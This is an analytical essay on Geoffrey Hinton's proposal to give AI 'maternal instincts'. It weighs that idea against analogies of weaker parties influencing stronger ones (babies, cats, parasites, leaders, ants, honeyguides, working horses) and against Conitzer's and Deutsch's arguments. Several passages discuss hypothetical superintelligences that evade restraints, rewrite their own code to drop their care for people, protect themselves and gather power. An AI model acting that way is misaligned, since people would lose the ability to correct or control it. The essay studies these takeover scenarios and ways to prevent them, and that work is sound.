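Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, says the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is a mother "being controlled by her baby". Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* covers the speech in which he said this, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Hinton said that companies would fail to keep AI submissive, because systems much smarter than people would find ways around any restraint. He proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI, so that it would still care about people after it had overtaken them, but admitted that he didn't know how to do this.

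Hinton explained the idea more fully in a December 2025 interview, Zhao's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He said a baby can control its mother because a great deal of evolution went into making this possible. She can't bear the sound of it crying, hormones reward her for being nice to it, and she genuinely cares about it. He suggested that political leaders don't count as another example, because they aren't much less intelligent than the people they lead.

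Hinton also addressed the worry that a superintelligence could rewrite its own code and delete the instinct. He argued that most mothers would refuse an offer to stop being bothered by their baby's crying, because they know it would be bad for the baby. An AI that cared about people would likewise refuse to stop caring. This is plausible, but the same reasoning applies to any goal. A system whose concern for people was slightly wrong would have just as much reason to preserve the mistake, so developers would have to get the instinct right before the system could resist being changed.

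Hinton has kept making the proposal in 2026, with some signs of doubt. In Toronto on 30 April he called it "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. A month later in New York, he complained that hardly anyone was working on making AI care about people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports his fear that a race to build the smartest AI will produce beings that "aren't nice" to us. At a festival in Tenerife in October, he questioned whether a protective disposition could last in a system that can change its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). In December he had sounded surer that it could. He doesn't rely on maternal instincts alone. He also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global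 body to contain AI, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

### Why mothers care

Parental care evolved because it spreads the parent's genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 when natural selection will favour helping another animal at a cost to oneself:

*rB > C*

*B* is the benefit to the animal that receives the help and *C* is the cost to the helper, both measured by the change in each animal's number of offspring. Relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance that a particular gene in the helper is also in the other animal because they both inherited it. For a mother and her child it is 0.5.

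Suppose feeding a child benefits the child by 10 and costs the mother 4. Then *rB* is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which exceeds 4, so genes that make mothers feed their children will spread. For a half-sister's child, *r* is 0.125 and *rB* is only 1.25, which is less than 4. For a stranger's child, *r* is effectively zero, and so is *rB*, however much the child would gain.

No mother does this calculation. Evolution gave mothers feelings that are triggered by crying, small faces and time spent together, and children who aren't relatives can trigger them too. Adoptive parents often love their children as much as any other parent does. In an interview in Early Childhood Matters (2025), the psychologist Alison Gopnik notes that human babies depend on fathers and other carers as well as their biological mothers, and holds that we love children because we care for them, not the other way round. This supports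 Hinton's argument, since it means that care can extend to someone who shares none of the carer's genes. But people have these feelings only because, for millions of years, most of the babies nearby were relatives.

An AI system is not related to humans, so its care for them would have to come from training. The nearest thing to relatedness is that developers copy systems that treat people well, so helpfulness gets a system copied in roughly the way that feeding a child helps a mother pass on her genes. Helpfulness no longer has this effect once people stop deciding which systems get copied.

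Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tried to produce care in a very small simulated world. People in it get thirsty, and a neural network can bring them water or continue its own task, which earns a reward. Balogh proves that a learner whose objective and inputs don't include what happens to the thirsty people will learn the same behavior however harm is defined. Concern for them therefore has to come from outside, so Balogh supplied a fixed definition of harm, trained the network to judge how acceptable each action was, and added a veto on unacceptable ones. Networks with these protections caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes.

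When care only scaled down the value of a harmful action, a large enough reward could still lead the network to take it, whereas no reward could override the veto. But this guarantee holds only while the veto and the rule for updating the network stay protected, and Balogh has no general result on whether the network would keep them if it could change them. Hinton's claim that an AI mother wouldn't want to switch off her care is therefore still a guess, even for a world as simple as this one, with four people and some water.

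### What a baby controls

A baby's influence over its mother is much closer to alignment than to control, which is what Hinton calls it. The baby can make her get up at three in the morning, but it can't choose what she feeds it, where the family lives or whether she has another child. She will hold it still for a vaccination while it screams, and she is right to. She acts on her own view of the baby's interests, which is why the baby does so well despite its very poor judgement.

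A baby also can do nothing if its mother stops caring. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy, whose work Gopnik draws on, has written about the enormous numbers of babies whom European parents left at foundling homes in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Many of those babies soon died. They presumably cried as hard as any others, but crying couldn't change their mothers' circumstances. The mothers were often poor or unmarried and had nobody to help them.

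The gap between a newborn and its mother is very wide, but it closes. Most parents expect their children to take over decisions about their own lives, and after twenty years the children can argue with them as equals. People would never catch up with a superintelligence that kept improving. According to BetaKit, Hinton showed a slide in Toronto expressing the hope that AI would want humans to realize their "full but rather limited potential". A caring superintelligence might give us a good deal of freedom within those limits, but it would decide how much we could handle.

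Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who helped to bring about the modern boom in AI, objects to this. She told CNN at the same conference that Hinton's proposal was "the wrong way to frame it", and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. In *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she describes AI as a tool with no values of its own. She is right that babies lack agency, but describing AI as a tool doesn't help with the situation Hinton fears, in which a system has begun to protect itself and gather power. People would then need either a way to stop the system or some reason for it to treat them well. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, told the conference that people should try to form collaborative relationships with AI rather than instil values in it, but the AI would still need a reason to keep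 collaborating.

Yann LeCun, by contrast, described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes his proposal to hardwire AI systems so that they can act only to complete objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, his guardrails include both empathy and subservience. Hinton thinks subservience can't last. Empathy would also be hard to build in. In a passage quoted in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, LeCun suggests a hard-wired drive that makes a system feel good when it perceives joy in nearby humans. A very capable system might find that drugging those people was the easiest way to satisfy the drive.

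Other critics doubt that a machine could have maternal instincts. The philosopher Paul Thagard, cited by TechCentral.ie, argues that in humans these instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom Lichtenberg quotes, says that researchers are creating "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of real beings, not beings themselves. Both may be right about feelings, but a machine that reliably protected people without feeling anything would be enough. Thagard's point matters more as a warning about reliability. A mother's body keeps her caring even when she is exhausted and could easily talk herself out of it, and nobody has shown what would play that role in a machine.

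An AI that cared for people as a mother does might also favour some of them over others. In a 2023 essay, Gopnik points out that people care for particular others, not for everyone equally. They feel bound to look after those close to them, even when they lose more by it than the other person gains. A mother with one place left in the lifeboat will give it to her own child. If a company built an AI that felt this way about its customers, or an army built one that felt this way about its own country, everyone else might be better off with a less devoted AI.

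### Cats that sound like babies

Cats get some of the benefits babies do, even though they aren't related to the people they live with. Karen McComb and colleagues (2009), in *The Cry Embedded within the Purr*, recorded ten cats purring, both when they wanted food and when they didn't. Fifty people listened to the recordings at equal volume and rated the food purrs as more urgent and less pleasant. Even people who had never owned a cat could hear the difference. The food purrs contained an additional high-pitched component, at a frequency close to that of a crying baby. When the researchers removed only this component, listeners found the purrs less urgent.

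The cat doesn't need to understand any of this; it only has to repeat whatever got it fed last time. This works even though the owner is far more intelligent, and an owner who has read the study will probably still feed the cat when it asks.

But the cat mostly influences when it gets breakfast. The owner can still put it on a diet if a vet says it is overweight, and purring will not change the owner's mind about having it neutered. The purr works only because it triggers a strong response that people already had to crying babies. A superintelligence would have no such response unless training had produced one, perhaps as a by-product of learning from human writing, and it might be able to remove a response it found inconvenient.

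### Parasites

A parasite can influence its host even when the host would be much better off resisting. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled organism that infects many mammals, can reproduce sexually only inside cats, including lions. It therefore benefits when a cat eats an infected rat. Manuel Berdoy, Joanne Webster and David Macdonald (2000) put rats in outdoor pens whose corners smelled of the rat itself, water, a rabbit or a cat. Healthy rats avoided the cat's corner, but infected rats didn't, and some seemed to prefer it.

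Biologists still argue about how specific this effect is. A 2020 study found that infected mice became less anxious in general and lost their fear of other predators too, which suggests that brain inflammation may explain much of the effect. Something similar may happen in the wild, since infected hyena cubs in Kenya's Masai Mara went closer to lions than uninfected cubs did.

The gap in intelligence is widest here, because the parasite has no brain. So a party doesn't need intelligence to change what a more intelligent one does. But the parasite doesn't choose anything. Its effect on the host evolved by natural selection over a vast number of generations, in which the hosts had no way to find out what was happening to them.

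A parasite has less control over a host that can discover how it is being steered. The Guinea worm comes out through a burning blister, usually on a person's leg. People put the leg in water to cool it, and the worm releases larvae that can infect anyone who drinks the water. Once health workers understood this, they kept patients away from ponds and taught people to filter their water. Cases fell from about 3.5 million in 1986 to 15 in 2024. Anyone who planned to steer a superintelligence through a hidden trigger left in its training would be relying on it being worse at investigating itself than people were at investigating the worm.

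### Leaders with smarter staff

LeCun's example of staff smarter than their leader is the only one here in which the weaker party gives orders. In *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, Harrison Dupré quotes him as saying that most people have no problem leading groups smarter than themselves, and that political, business and military leaders do it all the time.

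The leaders can correct their staff as well. Harry Truman had no college degree, while General Douglas MacArthur had graduated top of his class at West Point and commanded a war in Korea. In April 1951, after MacArthur publicly challenged his policy, Truman dismissed him, and MacArthur went home. Truman could do this without winning an argument with him or understanding Korea better than he did, because the other officers took their orders from the president, Congress controlled the army's money, and another general, Matthew Ridgway, was there to take over. Any officer thinking of siding with MacArthur would have expected the rest to stay loyal to Truman, and so would have expected that he'd probably end up in prison.

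That kind of control depends on the rest of the staff. It could work with AI if there were many independent systems that reported on one another and people could easily replace any of them. It would be much weaker if most of them were copies of one model with the same aims, because replacing one copy with another would change nothing. Leaders also need a way to judge the advice they get. A minister who distrusts one economist can ask another, and voters can notice whether prices are rising. If the gap in ability were much wider, AI systems might be giving both economists' advice and measuring the prices too.

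A leader in that position can keep the title for a long time after losing the power. In the seventh and eighth centuries the Frankish kings let their chief officials, the mayors of the palace, run the army and the treasury. Einhard, who was hardly neutral because he served the dynasty that replaced them, describes the last of these kings as having a throne, long hair, a small estate and an allowance paid at the mayor's discretion. He says the king gave ambassadors the answers he had been taught to give. In 751 the mayor, Pepin, had the king shaved and sent to a monastery.

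## Trade between unequal species

Some people hope that humans will be able to trade with a superintelligence, because a party too weak to give orders may still have something to sell. The usual reply is "we don't trade with ants". The argument is that people are so much stronger than ants that they can take anything they want from them, and that ants have nothing worth wanting anyway.

### What ants could sell

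Katja Grace (2023), in *We don’t trade with ants*, thinks the reply is wrong about ants. Ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carrying glue into cracks, or checking for smoke inside a wall. People could get almost none of this by force, since killing the ants would yield only their dirt and a few crumbs. The stronger side can grab things that already exist instead of trading for them, but trade also creates value when one party can do what the other needs.

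She estimates a wage for the ants. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar. Ants that forage for themselves usually bring home more than they eat, so an employer might have to offer $5. She bases her estimate of their work on a colony of meat ants that strips a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in perhaps three weeks, or about 70 grams a day. She guesses that people in a small cafeteria drop less than 50 grams of crumbs a day. The ants could therefore keep the floor clean for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

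The figures are slightly inconsistent. A million ants eating 2 kilograms a day would finish the bandicoot in less than a day, so the colony that took three weeks was presumably much smaller. But this mistake makes the ants look less useful than they would be, and their advantage over people would be much bigger inside a pipe than on a floor, so her conclusion that ants have labour to sell at a good price still seems right.

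Grace thinks we don't buy ants' labor because we can't communicate with them. We can't tell ants what to clean or make them understand that they will get sugar only if they do it, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. Even very simple messages would be enough for some trades. If we could tell the ants in a kitchen that leaving would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. AI systems can already talk to people, so they and we won't face this obstacle. Even a superintelligence with concepts beyond our grasp could tell us what it wanted done.

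People have sometimes worked with other species without communicating with them. Farmers have used ants against crop pests since about AD 400, and Chinese citrus growers built bamboo bridges between trees for the ants. This works because the ants eat the pests anyway. Communication matters when one party needs the other to do something it wouldn't otherwise do.

Grace suggests that it would help a lot if we could tell ants "go over there and we won't kill you", but this is barely a trade. Ants that accepted would be better off than ants that stayed, just as a shopkeeper who pays a gang not to burn down his shop is better off than one who refuses and loses it. A superintelligence could make us the same offer, and we would probably have to take it.

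Grace also concedes that we may end up with less to offer AI than talking ants would have to offer us, because ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything that people can. She thinks this could take a while, and that people might keep some niche uses even after AI had become very powerful.

Critics who replied to her essay are not reassured by that. They argue that a human body is the best possible equipment for very few goals, so a system that kept people only for their work would replace them once it had something better. Being useful would only delay our removal, so they think developers should concentrate on making AI care about human welfare. Someone else answered that AI currently can't do anything without people, and that nobody has explained how it would end this dependence. But the dependence could end gradually, because people are already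 trying to automate factories, mines and power stations for their own reasons.

### Honeyguides and honey-hunters

In parts of Africa, people have an exchange with a wild bird that works much as Grace imagines. The greater honeyguide eats beeswax and is very good at finding wild bees' nests, but the bees can sting it to death. People can subdue the bees with smoke and chop the nest open, but they have trouble finding nests. So the bird leads a person towards a nest, chattering and flying from tree to tree. The person takes the honey, and the bird eats the wax left behind. A Portuguese missionary described this in 1588, according to the University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016).

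Yao honey-hunters in northern Mozambique make a loud trill followed by a grunt, "brrr-hm", when they want a honeyguide to lead them. Claire Spottiswoode, Keith Begg and Colleen Begg tested whether the birds treat this sound as an invitation (*Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, 2016). Spottiswoode describes the method in *One good turn* (2017). On each of 72 walks, she and two honey-hunters went in a straight line through the bush for 15 minutes without talking, while a speaker played a recording every seven seconds. The recording was the Yao call on a third of the walks, a honey-hunter saying his own name or the Yao word for "honey" or "honeyguide" on another third, and a dove on the rest.

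According to Why Evolution Is True's *Honeyguides and humans* (2016), a honeyguide offered to lead the walkers on 66.7% of walks with the Yao call, 25% with the spoken words and 33.3% with the dove sound. The walkers found a nest on 54.2% of walks with the call and 16.7% with each of the other sounds. There were only 24 walks for each sound, so the percentages are rough, but chance is an unlikely explanation for gaps this large. The birds were also reliable on ordinary hunts, with 73 of 97 bird-led hunts ending at one or more nests, according to Science News' *Humans, birds communicate to collaborate*.

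The Hadza of northern Tanzania whistle to honeyguides instead. Spottiswoode and Wood, in *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides* (2023), played both peoples' calls in both places. In Tanzania, birds offered to guide on 81.5% of walks with the Hadza whistle and 24% with the Yao call. In Mozambique, the figures were 73.1% with the Yao call and 25.9% with the whistle. The birds have apparently learned the meaning of the local call. A Hadza man therefore has good reason to keep whistling, because switching to the Yao call would cut the number of nests he could expect to find from 2.8 an hour to about 1.2.

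Signals also vary over shorter distances. *Study shows humans use local dialects to communicate with honeyguides* (University of Cape Town, 2026) describes a study that recorded 131 honey-hunters in 13 Mozambican villages. The further apart two villages were, the more their calls differed, and hunters who had moved seemed to use the calls of their new village. All this supports Grace's claim that trade needs very little shared language. One sound for "I am looking for honey" and another for "follow me" are enough, and the bird doesn't need to understand why people want honey.

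The bird can't negotiate its share, however, and people decide what it gets. Wood, Pontzer and colleagues (2014), in *Mutualism and manipulation in Hadza-honeyguide interactions*, found that honeyguides increased the Hadza's rate of finding bees' nests by 560% and helped them get 8–10% of their diet. Yet the Hadza did not actively reward the birds, and hid, buried and burned honeycomb to keep them hungry and more likely to guide again. Many Yao hunters, by contrast, lay the wax on a bed of green leaves for the birds, which provide much the same service in both places.

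The Yao are generous partly because they believe that a cheated honeyguide will find them fewer nests or lead them to a dangerous animal. *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* (Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar fear there. Of 77 interviewed hunters whom a honeyguide had led to bees, 30 said that one had also led them to something else, such as a snake or an antelope, and 27 of those thought the bird did so on purpose. *To Bees or Not to Bees*, a 2025 study in Mozambique, concludes that honeyguides do sometimes lead people to other animals, but probably not as a punishment. If so, a false belief helps to keep the birds fed. A superintelligence that overestimated our power to punish it would probably soon discover the mistake.

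These partnerships can also end. According to *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* (van der Wal, Spottiswoode and colleagues, 2022), people stop following honeyguides when they take up beekeeping, find other sources of sugar, or lose access to the land. Spottiswoode writes that in South Africa the birds still call but few people listen. The birds at least have other food, since they also eat insects.

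In Eswatini the practice survives mainly as a pastime for boys who herd cattle, and only 12 of 79 hunters relied much on selling honey. People can evidently keep up a partnership they no longer need. One reply to Grace raises a similar possibility for AI. A system trained on human writing might want "authentic" human goods, much as some people pay extra for a hand-woven shawl. But it might merely like having people around, which would make us more like zoo animals than weavers.

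### Other ways for unequal species to live together

Species can live side by side for a long time without trading. One optimistic argument, which draws on evolutionary biology and game theory, holds that powerful parties with different goals usually end up cooperating, avoiding each other or paying each other no attention. Each arrangement is stable for a different reason:

| Relation | Example | Why it lasts | What could end it |
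|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | People and honeybees | The bees pollinate crops | A cheaper way to pollinate them |
| Cooperation despite a threat | Gelada monkeys and Ethiopian wolves | The wolves find rodents more easily near the monkeys, so they leave the young monkeys alone | A shortage of rodents |
| Avoidance | Swimmers and jellyfish | Swimming elsewhere costs less than killing the jellyfish | A very cheap way to kill them |
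| Indifference | People and most plankton | People rarely want anything from them | Human activity that changes the sea |

According to this argument, even a misaligned AI would probably treat us in one of these ways. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to wipe us out, but also easier to avoid us or work with us. The argument is that catastrophe is rare between animals, and that there is therefore no reason to expect worse odds between AI and humans.

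Outcomes between unequal species do vary, which people who think only of lions or ants tend to forget. The argument's odds are much less convincing, because most of the species that people ignore have never had anything people wanted. Counting them is weak evidence about how a conflict over land or energy would go. The argument also includes the concession that people have done great harm to rainforest species without meaning to.

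Ability also affects the odds of harm. People in 1500 could hardly have harmed the ocean's plankton, but people today are warming the water it lives in, and most of them still never think about plankton. Greater ability can also make partners unnecessary. At Twofold Bay in Australia, orcas used to herd whales towards human hunters, who killed the whales and shared the meat. Settlers killed two of these orcas, and many others then left. Van der Wal and colleagues add that rifles, motorboats and exploding harpoons reduced people's need for help from orcas, dolphins and wolves. So far, people have mostly given up these partnerships as they have become more capable.

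### Comparative advantage

Economists have a reason to expect trade even if AI becomes better than people at everything. David Ricardo explained it in 1817 using England and Portugal's trade in cloth and wine. Both parties can gain from trade if they differ in how much of one good they must give up to make another.

Suppose an AI can make 100 units of good A or 100 of good B in an hour, while a human can make 1 of A or 4 of B. The AI is far better at both. But to make one unit of B, the AI must give up one unit of A, while the human gives up only a quarter of a unit. The human therefore has a *comparative advantage* in B.

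If one B trades for half an A, the human can spend an hour making 4 B and trade them for 2 A, whereas she could have made only 1 A herself in that time. The AI gives 2 A for the 4 B, and making them itself would have meant making 4 fewer A. Both gain at any rate between a quarter of an A and one A per B.

The price of a B can't go above one A, because the AI would do better to make its own. The human can therefore earn at most 4 A an hour. If she needs 6 A to stay alive for every hour she works, she can starve even though every trade benefits her. Ricardo's argument shows that trading is better than not trading, but not that anyone will earn enough to live on.

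An improvement in the AI doesn't necessarily lower the limit on her wage. If it could make 1,000 of either good an hour, it would still give up one A for each B it made, and she could still earn up to 4 an hour. If it improved only at A, from 100 an hour to 200, it would give up 2 A for each B, and she could earn up to 8 an hour, which is enough to live on. Workers would therefore do best if AI advanced quickly at most jobs and slowly at a few that people could still do. A superintelligence would probably advance most slowly at physical jobs, and robots could take those over later. Her living costs could also rise above 6 if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy.

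Dealing with people also takes time. The AI could make 4 B by itself in 2.4 minutes. If explaining the job to the human and checking her work took longer than that, hiring her would not be worthwhile even if she worked for free. Being able to talk to AI systems might therefore not be enough to make us good trading partners, because talking to us might be too slow.

The example also assumes that the AI can only trade with the human or leave her alone. If it could take her workshop and fill it with faster machines, it might gain more than it would by trading with her.

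### What happened to working horses

People used horses alongside engines for most of the nineteenth century. The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900, about six times as many as in 1840, even though railways had spread across the country. Trains replaced horses on long journeys, but horses still had to haul goods to and from the station, so the railways created more work for horses than they took away. The number peaked at around 26 million in the 1910s. Trucks and tractors then took over the remaining work, and by 1960 about 3 million were left. Owners bred fewer horses and sent many of the old ones to slaughter.

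A horse in 1950 could pull a plough as well as earlier generations had, but farmers replaced it because its work was worth less than its feed cost (4 against 6, in the terms of the example). Around 1915, roughly a quarter of American cropland grew food for horses and mules, and a farmer who bought a tractor could use that land to grow crops for sale. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the early 1980s that human workers might be replaced in the same way.

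People have several protections that horses lacked, including the ability to own property. Horses owned nothing, so all the gains from tractors went to people. If the human in the example owned a tenth of the AI, she would receive up to 10 A an hour, before running costs, and would not have to work. But many people own very little and would get nothing this way unless someone gave them a share.

People can vote for government support. Governments already tax some people to support others who can't work, and they could do much more of this if AI made a country very rich. People can also move, retrain, and look for jobs in which customers prefer a person, whereas horses couldn't choose their employers. People also buy things, which gives companies a reason to make what they want. This protection is limited, because people whose work is worth nothing can buy things only if they have money from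 another source.

Property and votes can protect people whose work nobody needs, as they protect retired people. But retired people live among workers who expect to grow old themselves and who often have parents drawing a pension. A superintelligence would never expect to become a human. If it ran the economy, property and votes would protect humans only as long as humans could still make it obey their laws.

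The number of horses in the United States has partly recovered, to around 7 million, but it is still far lower than when people needed their work. Horses are now kept mostly for riding, racing and company. Like the honeyguides of Eswatini, they still have a place in people's lives largely because people enjoy having them around.

### Bargaining while people are still needed

American horses had the most bargaining power in about 1915. If they could have negotiated, that was the time to ask for a guaranteed pasture in 1960. Some people think humans should try something similar with AI. We could help AI systems while they still need us, in return for a promise that they will leave us a tiny share of the universe once they don't. One person who replied to Grace suggested 0.000001%.

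The honeyguide's deal is much easier to enforce than a human's bargain with an AI. The bird gets its wax soon after the hunt, and it could stop guiding if it found nothing to eat. A human who helps an AI today would have to wait, perhaps for decades, and by the time the AI broke its promise she would have nothing left to withhold. She would therefore need to know in advance whether it meant to keep its word. The person who suggested the bargain recognized that anyone who could read an AI's intentions that well might simply build a safe one.

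Checking one promise may be easier than checking everything a system wants. An AI might also keep a promise to people to protect its reputation, if it still needed partners who would refuse to deal with a cheat. Those partners could be other AI systems, but they would have to see its treatment of humans as evidence of how it would treat them. They might not, just as a Yao hunter who learns that his neighbour cheats honeyguides may still trust him with money.

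## Whether a less capable species could say what it wants

Even if a superintelligence kept every promise and did whatever people asked, people would still have to work out what to ask for. Simple bargains need very few shared concepts, as honeyguides show, but the most valuable things a superintelligence could do might be things nobody had thought of.

*What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (Conitzer, 2025) is the fullest treatment of this problem. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, points out that no human can give an example of an option that no human could think of. He therefore imagines that ants had somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, and writes seven short memoirs by those humans.

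Alignment here means that the humans do what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts. Humans who looked after ants according to human ideas of ant welfare would not count as aligned. Conitzer assumes that each kind of alignment is technically possible and that nobody enhances the ants' brains.

### Seven memoirs

Disease kills the ants in four of the memoirs. In the first, the humans do only immediate tasks. They build bridges for their colony and throw spears at anteaters, and they care more about killing an anteater than about their own safety. They never study the world, so when ants start dying in large numbers, they don't know what to do. They aren't especially troubled by this, because they are still doing their tasks well.

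The humans in the third memoir may study in their spare time, but their work for the ants stays the same. They identify the fungus that is killing the colonies and do nothing about it. As more ants die, the humans have fewer bridges to build and more time for science. Conitzer thinks an AI could end up like this if it learned by copying demonstrations, or if people forbade it to act on theories they couldn't understand.

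In the fourth memoir, the humans are only allowed to give the ants information. The humans learn to tell the ants where food and predators are, although some ants still can't escape a predator they know about. They find it impossible to explain infectious disease to an ant. This memoir corresponds to proposals for AI that only answers questions, such as the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues.

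The humans in the fifth memoir are allowed to act on their own theories, but only in ways ants would recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from the colony, but they can't use an antifungal, because that is too far beyond what an ant could understand. As a result, many colonies collapse.

All four of these rules limit the humans in some way to what the ants understand, which does not include the cure. The humans have more freedom in the other three memoirs.

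In the second, the humans may do anything, but they want the satisfaction of killing an anteater near a colony. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and drop anteaters beside the ants' nests to spear them. Some anteaters eat a lot of ants first, which saddens the humans. People who read the well-known story about an AI that turns everything into paperclips can see what its makers did wrong, but the ants could not have foreseen an anteater farm, and nobody could explain one to them afterwards.

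In the sixth memoir, the ant hill is sacred, so the humans may do anything to protect the ants except change the hill or the rest of their surroundings. They fill Mars with laboratories, take over other planets, and work on moving the Earth to safety as the Sun ages. The ants are very safe, but they can never live anywhere else, even if they would have liked to, because a hill on another planet would have to be slightly different. The humans devote a growing part of the galaxy to one species that doesn't know what a planet is. Conitzer allows that some people might accept this arrangement. He also warns that readers may judge it too harshly because they sympathize with the humans, who stand in for machines.

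In the seventh memoir, by a spaceship engineer, humans try to do what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides what that is, and it has ruled that ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would be a different creature. The Council could instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but then it would mostly be following its own view of what is good for ants.

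Conitzer concludes that ants seem to have no completely satisfactory way to direct humans. But most of his rules concern actions, and a person can ask for a result without knowing how to achieve it. Patients ask doctors to cure infections without knowing how antibiotics work. If the ants could have said "keep our colonies alive", that instruction would have allowed the antifungal. People have many general concepts like this, and can add "ask us first if you aren't sure we would approve".

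The problem returns when a new option makes it unclear what a general concept covers. In 1900 a patient who asked a doctor to keep him alive did not need to define "alive". By the 1960s a ventilator could keep the heart beating in someone whose brain had permanently stopped working, and in 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed that doctors treat such patients as dead. People could argue about this and settle on a rule because they understood what a ventilator did. So people's ability to tell a superintelligence what they want depends a good deal on whether they could understand its inventions well enough to revise their instructions.

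### Where Conitzer thinks the analogy breaks

Conitzer himself says the analogy is "very much broken" in one respect, because humans and ants both evolved, whereas AI is something quite different that people make. Real ants also have no means of aligning anyone, and humans who had never been free to develop would hardly write memoirs or invent spears. He thinks none of this matters for his purpose, which is to ask what success would look like, not how to achieve it.

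The difference in origin seems to matter more than he allows. Humans never learned to think in ant concepts, whereas language models learn from an enormous amount of writing in which people explain what they want, complain about what they got and argue over what they should want. A council of such models would have far better evidence about human wishes than the Council in the memoir has about ants. It would still have to guess what people would say about options nobody has written about.

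Conitzer also asks why talented researchers work on methods that seem to fail in his memoirs. He suspects that many of them imagine an AI that is not as far above us as we are above ants, and he considers five versions of this idea.

One possibility is that AI might surpass us only slightly. Perhaps it would understand every subject about as well as a gifted person could understand one after a lifetime of study, and people could then still contribute to decisions. Conitzer doubts that human intelligence is near a maximum, given how recently humans appeared. He finds it more plausible that language and culture let us keep extending what we can understand, but he sees no reason to be confident that this will cover everything important. He mentions quantum physics, which people still have trouble understanding intuitively after a century.

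He finds it more realistic that an AI could be vastly better than us at a few things and worse at others. Such an AI might release an organism that kills everyone, yet be unable to keep itself running for more than a year. Another might imitate people well enough to be dangerous while understanding very little. A fourth kind of AI would not be superintelligent but could build a system that was. People might want its help aligning the new system, but it would probably know as little as we do about how things look to a superintelligence.

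In the fifth version, the AI exceeds us intellectually but has no access to what it is like to be human. Conitzer compares it to a scientist who knows everything about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. People would know something relevant that the AI did not, and alignment would consist largely of conveying it to the AI. He thinks the comparison with ants is especially strained here, because the humans in the memoirs do have experiences.

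He adds that researchers may be working on the problems where they can make progress. He doesn't object to that, as long as they don't assume that training a chatbot to be polite solves the problem for a superintelligence.

Conitzer suggests that this problem may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that anyone who could solve it really well could also solve every other problem in philosophy. He adapts the term from computer science, which uses "complete" in a similar way. One of those philosophical problems is moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong. That view might make people more comfortable leaving decisions to a superintelligence that could discover those facts. Conitzer doesn't think we should despair. When a problem is probably too hard to solve exactly, computer scientists often look for a method that works reasonably well, and people might do the same with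 alignment if they are not racing to build the system.

### Universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, rejects the comparison with ants. He calls humans universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that anyone can. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a forum discussion, quotes his argument from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Deutsch was replying to the astronomer Martin Rees, who speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

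Deutsch starts from the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program any other computer can run, given enough time and memory, and he holds that human brains are universal in this sense. If we fail to understand something because we are too slow or can't remember enough, we can use computers to help us, as we have long used pencil and paper. If Rees means that we would still not understand it, Deutsch thinks this amounts to claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which is close to an appeal to the supernatural.

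In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, David Deutsch discusses the idea that AI could be to us as we are to ants. He says part of such a gap would be hardware, which we could fix by adding more. He doesn't think special brain circuits would give a lasting advantage either, because an artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job. He guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a human mind, though he thinks making them would be highly immoral. In his view, the program we run is the main thing that separates us from apes, and no further program could put an AI on a higher level than us.

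The step about the supernatural is the weakest, because an explanation could be natural and still require someone to keep ten thousand facts in mind at once, which no human can do. Deutsch would presumably answer that we could add memory to the brain. But Conitzer assumes that nobody does this, and asks what people could sensibly request with the brains they have. Deutsch's claim is about what people could understand with unlimited improvements to their brains, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

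Deutsch's critics also focus on these limits. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) compares his view to the claim that all universal computers are equally capable, which is false because they differ in memory and speed. One participant in the forum discussion argues that limited memory also limits which theories a person can entertain. Another replies that we can create more memory whenever we need it.

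A third objection is that someone can follow a calculation without understanding it. One participant says that in kindergarten he could have learned to carry out every operation in Boolean logic without knowing why he was doing it. He thinks that a future version of himself with a gradually expanded brain might come to understand anything, but couldn't necessarily explain it to him now. If a superintelligence needs an instruction today, the present person has to give it.

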